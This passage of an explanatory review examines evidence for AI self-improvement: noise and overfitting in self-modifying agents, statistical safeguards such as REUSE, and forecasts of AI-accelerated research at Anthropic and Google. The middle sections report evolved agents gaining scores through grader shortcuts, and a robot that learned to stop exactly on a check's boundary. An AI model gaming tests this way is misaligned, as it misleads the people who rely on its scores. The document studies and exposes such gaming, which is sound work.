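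The census also misses work that doesn't use the phrase, and it counts what papers report, which may be less than their authors did. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 well-known works, nearly all from outside their search. When a test is missing, readers have no way to check the claim, though it may still be true.

Twenty-four of the 114 studies themselves reported gains in development that carried over only partly or not at all. Most of the others didn't report both kinds of score in a way that would reveal such a failure, so this is not a failure rate. Some of the cases are striking:

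- **A robot that stopped at the boundary.** A system for learning robot skills accepted changes only if they passed several checks, including one on a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never once completed the task it was meant to learn. One check counted the robot as having reached an object once it was inside an imaginary sphere, and it learned to stop exactly on the surface.
- **Shrinking gains on heart recordings.** ECG-RSI cut its error rate on the cases that guided its changes from 40 to 21 per cent in three rounds. The gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points in successive rounds.
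- **The highest score with almost no transfer.** In a study of scaffolds called RRSI, the version without any safeguard against overfitting reached the highest development score, 92.8. On tasks of a different kind, it was within a point of the original scaffold.
- **Partial transfer in coding.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, raised a coding agent's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to about 93 per cent. According to Chen and colleagues, the same scaffold gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, neither of which had guided its changes.

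### How luck produces a rising score

A self-modifying system that accepts whatever scores highest will appear to improve even if none of its changes has any effect. Chen and colleagues calculate the size of this apparent gain. Suppose a system scores its original version and 99 useless changes, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and accepts a change whenever it beats the current best. On average, it will accept 4.2 changes and report a gain of 2.5σ. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, σ is about 3.5 percentage points, so the system would appear to gain nearly 9 points.

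The count of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of progress. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which is not far above what luck alone would produce under these assumptions, so the evidence that it improved has to come from its held-out results. In real systems the errors are partly shared because every version faces the same tasks, so the false gain may be smaller.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in working systems that leave the language model unchanged and evolve its prompts, written skills, memory or scaffold. They took every version from 16 runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and tested each one eight more times on the tasks that had guided selection. Recorded scores had risen by 7 to 9 points during the runs, but on retesting the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

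The problem was telling which ideas were good. Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills and tested each 16 times on ten new tasks. When each task could use its own best skill, scores were about 3.4 points higher than luck could explain. But in a similar pool of 100 skills, choosing the better of two from a single attempt at each task was right 49.7 per cent of the time. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better.

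The same noise makes it hard to compare methods. In nine papers on such systems, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the score from one run typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.1² / 3.4² ≈ 23

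runs of each method. Only six of the 171 results that Zeng and colleagues surveyed averaged more than one run.

### Reusing the same benchmark

Using the same tasks again and again makes matters worse. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways in which a system can accept a change that doesn't really help:

- It picks the best of several candidates, which favours lucky ones.
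- It runs many tests, so some will give a false positive.
- It designs later candidates in response to earlier scores, so they come to fit the peculiarities of those particular tasks.

Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two but assume that nobody used the test results to design the candidates. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved a guarantee that avoids this assumption by limiting in advance what the system could become. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, instead limits feedback by telling the component that proposes changes only which candidate was accepted, if any, without giving it any scores.

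This makes it possible to count everything the system could have learned from the test. With K candidates in each round, a system that has accepted p changes in the previous t − 1 rounds has one of

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which it accepted something. REUSE divides a fixed allowance for error, such as 5 per cent, among all the comparisons that any history could lead to. It accepts a candidate only if its wins over the current version, on tasks where the two differ, would be improbable enough by chance.

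The evidence required grows slowly, even though the number of possible histories grows very quickly. With eight candidates per round and half of the 5 per cent allowance going to this test, a first-round candidate that differs from the current version on 1,000 tasks must win about 550 of them. By round 100, after five acceptances, there are more than two trillion possible histories, and such a candidate must win about 650.

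Sun and colleagues tried this on a program that predicts the type of forest from map data. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the run 30 times. With 2,000 test examples, accepting the best-scoring candidate led to about 390 accepted changes, 75 of which didn't help on a separate set of 50,000 examples. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, and all of them helped. Both methods ended with a true gain of about 7.0 points.

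The false acceptances therefore did almost no harm to the final program, and the reused examples overstated its gain by only 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues also cite studies of widely reused benchmarks that found less overfitting than theory allows. But many agents evolve on sets of about 60 tasks, and a benchmark of that size has nearly six times as much noise as one of 2,000. The guarantee also covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test, so it can't support extrapolation.

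### Gains in a model that never changed

Some researchers consider which problems a model has newly learned to solve, as well as its average score. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a model that had received no further training. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It never solved 25 of them. Given another 128 attempts at each, the same model solved seven of the 25. A measure already in use would count this as gaining the ability to solve 28 per cent of the problems previously beyond the model.

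Each of the seven gains consisted of a single correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. A quarter of such problems would therefore look newly solved even if the model had not changed.

Requiring two correct answers removed all seven in one comparison, but that may have been luck. Xu and colleagues had trained several versions of the model and tested the untrained one before each, which gave them 11 separate evaluations of it. When they compared these with one another in every order, 5.8 per cent of the unreached problems still appeared to be newly solved under this requirement, and in the worst pair 13.6 per cent did.

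The audit pooled the 11 evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem and left only ten problems unsolved. For each problem, it tested whether a trained model succeeded more often than chance could explain, correcting for the number of problems tested. When the audit treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained one, the test found no gains.

They then compared ways of training the model over three rounds. In self-training, the model learned only from its own solutions that passed a filter, which kept either those that agreed with its majority answer or those that reached the known correct answer. In distillation, it learned from the correct solutions of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Each method started with about the same number of examples, drawn from the same problems.

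| Training examples | Runs | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority answer | 3 | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 2 |
| Own solutions, correct answer | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
| Stronger model's solutions, correct answer | 3 | +13.0 to +15.8 | 8 to 11 |

The 22 problems are those the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation's advantage on them was larger than its overall advantage would predict, probably because self-training can only reinforce solutions the model already finds, while the larger model supplies ones it rarely or never finds. Distillation improved five of the ten problems that the untrained model never solved in at least one run, and self-training improved two, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about those ten.

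Xu and colleagues tested one family of models with a short period of training, and they say their results don't rule out that self-training can sometimes extend a model's abilities. They also found that, on a larger set of 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, training the model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy by 5.6 points but left it failing 106 problems it had usually solved before. Chance alone would account for about eight of these failures.

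### How much one rule explains

Luck can't explain the largest reported gains, which run to 30 points or more. Zeng and colleagues audited such gains on 12 benchmarks with three language models. They read the evolved prompts and skills line by line, picked the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the single instruction recovered a median of 90 per cent of the gain.

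Where they found that a benchmark rewarded a shortcut, they repaired it and scored the same evolved agents again. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4 nano, in points:

| Benchmark | Rule | Reported gain | Gain from the rule alone | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Give only the number requested | 55.3 | 54.7 | 1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Write computed values, never formulas | 31.1 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
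| LiveMathematicianBench | Choose the option that says a stronger result can be proved | 27.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA | Give only the shortest answer | 23.3 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| DocVQA | Copy only the shortest matching words from the document | 21.0 | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| PUPA | Replace personal details with placeholders | 18.3 | 19.3 | no repair needed |
| HoVer | Search for the articles still missing | 7.8 | 3.3 | no repair needed |

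Over all the repaired benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Most of the shortcuts were simple. The SpreadsheetBench grader did not calculate formulas when it read cells, so it treated every formula as a blank. The AIME grader accepted only bare whole numbers. In LiveMathematicianBench, the option about a stronger result was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared.

The diagnosis was right, but adding the rule for that option to the original agent did not help with GPT-5.4 nano. The model chose the option on only 4 per cent of the questions where that option was correct. It chose it on 67 per cent of them with the full evolved skill, which gave a reason and repeated the instruction at the end.

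A gain that comes from one rule can still be real. PUPA tests whether a model can get outside help without revealing a user's private details, so the model should replace those details with placeholders. The audit shows that a short instruction was enough to produce most of these gains, and the repairs show which gains depended on faulty scoring.

The repaired results are limited because correct scoring raised the original agents close to full marks on some benchmarks, which left little room for improvement. On DocVQA, for example, they scored between 88 and 94 per cent after the repair. But on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about office documents, the original agents had at least 35 points left to gain, and the evolved prompts and skills still added almost nothing.

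Zeng and colleagues could usually explain the gains that survived. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several articles, one method had learned to find about 10 percentage points more of the relevant articles. The gains on HoVer, which tests fact-checking, also came from better searching. Much of the remaining gain on SpreadsheetBench came from avoiding functions that the repaired grader's software couldn't calculate, which is another adaptation to the test.

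The audit found an even simpler cause on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where two methods for evolving scaffolds gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent could remember only its last two steps. In one run, changing only that setting gained 29 points.

### Whether a gain needs an explanation

Adding one rule, repairing a grader and lengthening an agent's memory are interventions in Woodward's sense. They make it possible to predict where a gain will persist, which nobody could infer from the rise in the score alone. The longer memory should help any agent that forgets what it has just done, but it would do little for one that already keeps its full history. Writing values instead of formulas should help wherever software reads a spreadsheet without calculating it, but it would hurt a user who expects the total to change when they correct a figure.

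A system might also make better changes to itself by looking for the causes of its failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on one failed task. Liu and colleagues let their agent compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare a failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose a task depends on five abilities and the agent fails because it lacks one of them. A single failure leaves five possible causes. If the same weakness also makes the agent fail a second task that shares only two of those abilities, two possible causes remain. The scaffold from Liu and colleagues' system transferred to SWE-bench Pro, while one from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which works from single failures, lost 3.4 points there. This fits the idea that better diagnosis leads to changes that transfer, but the two systems also choose their tasks differently.

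One reply is that if the held-out tests are broad enough, nobody needs to know what caused a gain. Doctors prescribe drugs that work in trials even when nobody knows how they work. Chen and colleagues accept that a protected final test can show that a system is better, and REUSE guarantees real improvements without any information about why they work. Tests can also vary the conditions. Srikanth and colleagues found that the final AIDE² agent beat the original with three language models, two of which were not used in selection.

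For tasks and conditions like those tested, this reply seems right, and held-out tests are better evidence than a plausible story about the code. But tests can cover many subjects and still keep something important constant. HotpotQA, SearchQA, DocVQA and OfficeQA cover trivia, scanned pages and office documents, and the released version of each rewarded the barest possible answer. An agent that had learned to give bare answers on one of them would probably have gained on the other three. Its developers could then have reported transfer to three held-out benchmarks, although the agent knew no more than before. The grading method was constant across these benchmarks, as the mass of the Sun was in Kepler's data. More benchmarks with the same kind of grader would not expose the problem, but someone who knew why the score had risen would know to change the grader.

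An average over many tasks can also hide where a system got worse. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested 24 self-modified versions of four scientific research agents on 20 held-out tasks. The average change ranged from a loss of 3.3 per cent to a gain of 2.6 per cent, and half of the versions did worse on average than their originals. Every version did worse on at least eight of the 20 tasks, and some did worse on 12 despite improving on average. A scientist with a new task could not tell from a positive average whether to use the modified agent, and would need to know what the tasks it did better on had in common.

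## Extrapolating the speed-up of AI research by AI

A company that uses its AI models to help build better ones is also a self-modifying system, although people still do much of the work. If the better models then speed up the research, progress could keep getting faster. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people use the term for any technology that helps to improve itself, and others only for one that does so without human help. It is hard to show that gains compound even in a single program, and harder in a whole laboratory, which nobody can easily rerun from the same starting point.

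### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed public measurement of this speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, between August and October 2026. They studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

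The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at the model Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes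 other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up was catching up.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Employees also reported large benefits from using AI, mostly as an assistant. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so what started the acceleration may differ from what sustains it now.

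Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions, outsiders can see the trend and very little of the evidence about its causes.

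### What Google and Anthropic have said

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news story about the report, AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

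That difference is a 30 per cent faster pace, about the lowest figure METR considers plausible for Anthropic. Google's data are therefore consistent with either a modest speed-up or none, and the two reports conflict less than they seem to. Google's newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to greater investment and computing power.

On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant models released after the October report, but both statements could be true of the same models. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may be keeping the pace from falling, and its contribution would not be visible in a steady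 trend.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. In an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is largely a forecast.

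### Fitting a curve to the pace

Suppose that a laboratory's pace of progress is 1 in year 0, 1.4 in year 1 and 2 in year 2. At least four simple rules come close to these figures, where t is the number of years:

| Rule | Pace | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off at 3 | 3/(1 + 2 × 2⁻ᵗ) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Straight line | 1 + t/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
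| Steady exponential growth | 2^(t/2) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 8 |
| Runaway growth | 4/(4 − t) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | infinite from year 4 |

For the first two years, the rules stay within 0.2 of one another, which is less than a sixth of the width of METR's confidence interval. A third year of data would distinguish the runaway rule from the others, but the other three would still differ by less than half a point.

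Real figures raise the same problem. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier, in February. If the share rose from exactly 1 to 26 per cent and kept rising at the same rate in percentage points, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it kept multiplying by 26 every six months, it would reach 100 per cent in November 2026. An S-shaped curve is more realistic because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, and the standard one reaches 90 per cent in about February 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

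### The case for extrapolating trends

People who extend trends have a fairly good record in AI. A trend reflects all the causes at work, even ones nobody has identified, and continues as long as they keep acting in the same way. Arguments from particular causes often leave something out. METR would have been surprised by a marked acceleration at Anthropic, because diminishing returns and the need for more compute should have made one difficult. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

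Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, have also continued. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from a research centre at MIT, reports that this length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a full day, with a 50 per cent success rate, in early 2027. The speaker called this a fairly compelling argument for anyone who believes in straight lines on logarithmic plots.

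Growth then sped up beyond that trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online article, puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Starting from one-hour tasks, threefold annual growth leads to nine-hour tasks after two years, and tenfold growth leads to 100-hour tasks. Someone who extended the old trend would have been right that AI would soon handle much longer tasks, but would have greatly underestimated how soon. The record is therefore stronger evidence for continued progress than for any particular rate.

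The article also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, and gives a causal reason. Companies have been using a rising share of their compute for reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1 per cent of its compute this way can increase the amount tenfold with little effect on the rest of its work. Once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it without buying more compute. Anthropic's index had shown no such slowdown by October 2026, although it measures something different.

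Breaking a trend into parts can show where it is heading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Extending that trend would give growth well above tenfold the next year. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and total growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the revenue was rising. If both companies kept to their own rates, total growth would approach tenfold but not exceed it.

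### What a causal forecast needs

Cunningham and colleagues set out a model of how AI research could speed itself up. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model. Higher efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It can make the next advance harder or easier to find, and it produces more capable models, which then help with the research. Progress accelerates by itself, with the number of staff and the amount of compute held fixed, if

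a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in new progress that follows directly from a 1 per cent rise in efficiency, b is the percentage change in the models' capabilities from the same rise, and c is the percentage change in new progress from a 1 per cent rise in capabilities.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5. If c is 0.8, the sum is 0.9, and the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a fifth by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. If c is 1.2, the sum is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about a quarter over the same tenfold increase. AI contributes to research in both cases, but progress speeds up without more staff or compute only in the second.

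Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch index. They calculate that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9 per cent a point, and by a factor of 4 at 15 per cent. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so the model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

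METR's later estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has passed this threshold. METR found that training compute had not started growing faster, but it did not find that progress would have accelerated without any growth in compute.

A causal forecast also has to identify the bottlenecks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These were informal polls, and people may well overestimate their own gains. But even a true twelvefold gain could fit with a doubling for the whole company. Suppose that research is a series of steps, and that AI speeds up some of them twelvefold and doesn't affect the rest. If the faster steps used to take 55 per cent of the time, the work now takes

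0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of the time it did before, so the pace has doubled. Even if AI did those steps instantly, the pace would be only 1/0.45, or 2.2 times the original. If AI had instead made every step twice as fast, a better model might double the pace again. The past trend would look the same in both cases.

*My picture of the present in AI* uses similar reasoning to estimate that speeding up engineering work by a factor of 1.6 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is only part of the relevant labour, and research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list three other possible bottlenecks: compute for running AI researchers, compute for training new models, and data. Staff could also become a bottleneck if AI can't do some part of the work, such as judging which ideas are worth trying.

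To estimate these limits, researchers would need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research spending between people, compute and data, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures. Anthropic has redacted at least some of these figures.

Even with good data, the present pace of AI research could be a poor guide to its future pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from self-amplifying progress, in which the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Suppose an improvement worth 10 units leads to one worth 9 and then 8.1 in one laboratory, but to one worth 11 and then 12.1 in another. The laboratories look much alike over the first two cycles, but by the tenth, the latest improvement is worth 3.5 units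 in the first and 26 in the second. A laboratory could therefore make rapid progress without self-amplification, or become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

### The forecasts of Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind about how soon AI will surpass people. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

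Patel's main reason is the recent run of AI results in mathematics. He thinks the skill behind them, solving well-defined problems by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, will be even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians often value a new theory more than the answer to a particular question, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central idea, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

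The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, which is a fair point about how far problem-solving alone can go. However, checking a formal proof takes little compute, while testing a new training method on a large model takes a lot, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

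Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his doubts on limits of this kind. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he considers a company with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data, apart from what AI generates. Better AI would use these resources more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before running out. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that limitations such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly.

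Erdil and Patel can accept the same measurements and still disagree, because past data provide little evidence about progress with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. The two have risen together, so we can't tell from the record how much progress better algorithms would bring without more compute, just as we can't tell how a star's mass affects orbits from records of planets around a single star.

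Patel's forecast for every field requires a second extrapolation, from AI research to everything else. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills AI research needs but improve less at other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. His forecast therefore depends on automated research supplying those abilities.

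A laboratory could investigate the disagreement about compute by giving several similar teams the same research problem and the same fixed amount of compute, with last year's models for some teams and the newest for the others. If the newer models found better algorithms only until the teams ran out of compute for experiments, Erdil's doubts would look stronger. If each new generation of models found larger improvements with the same compute, the loop that Patel expects would be much more plausible.
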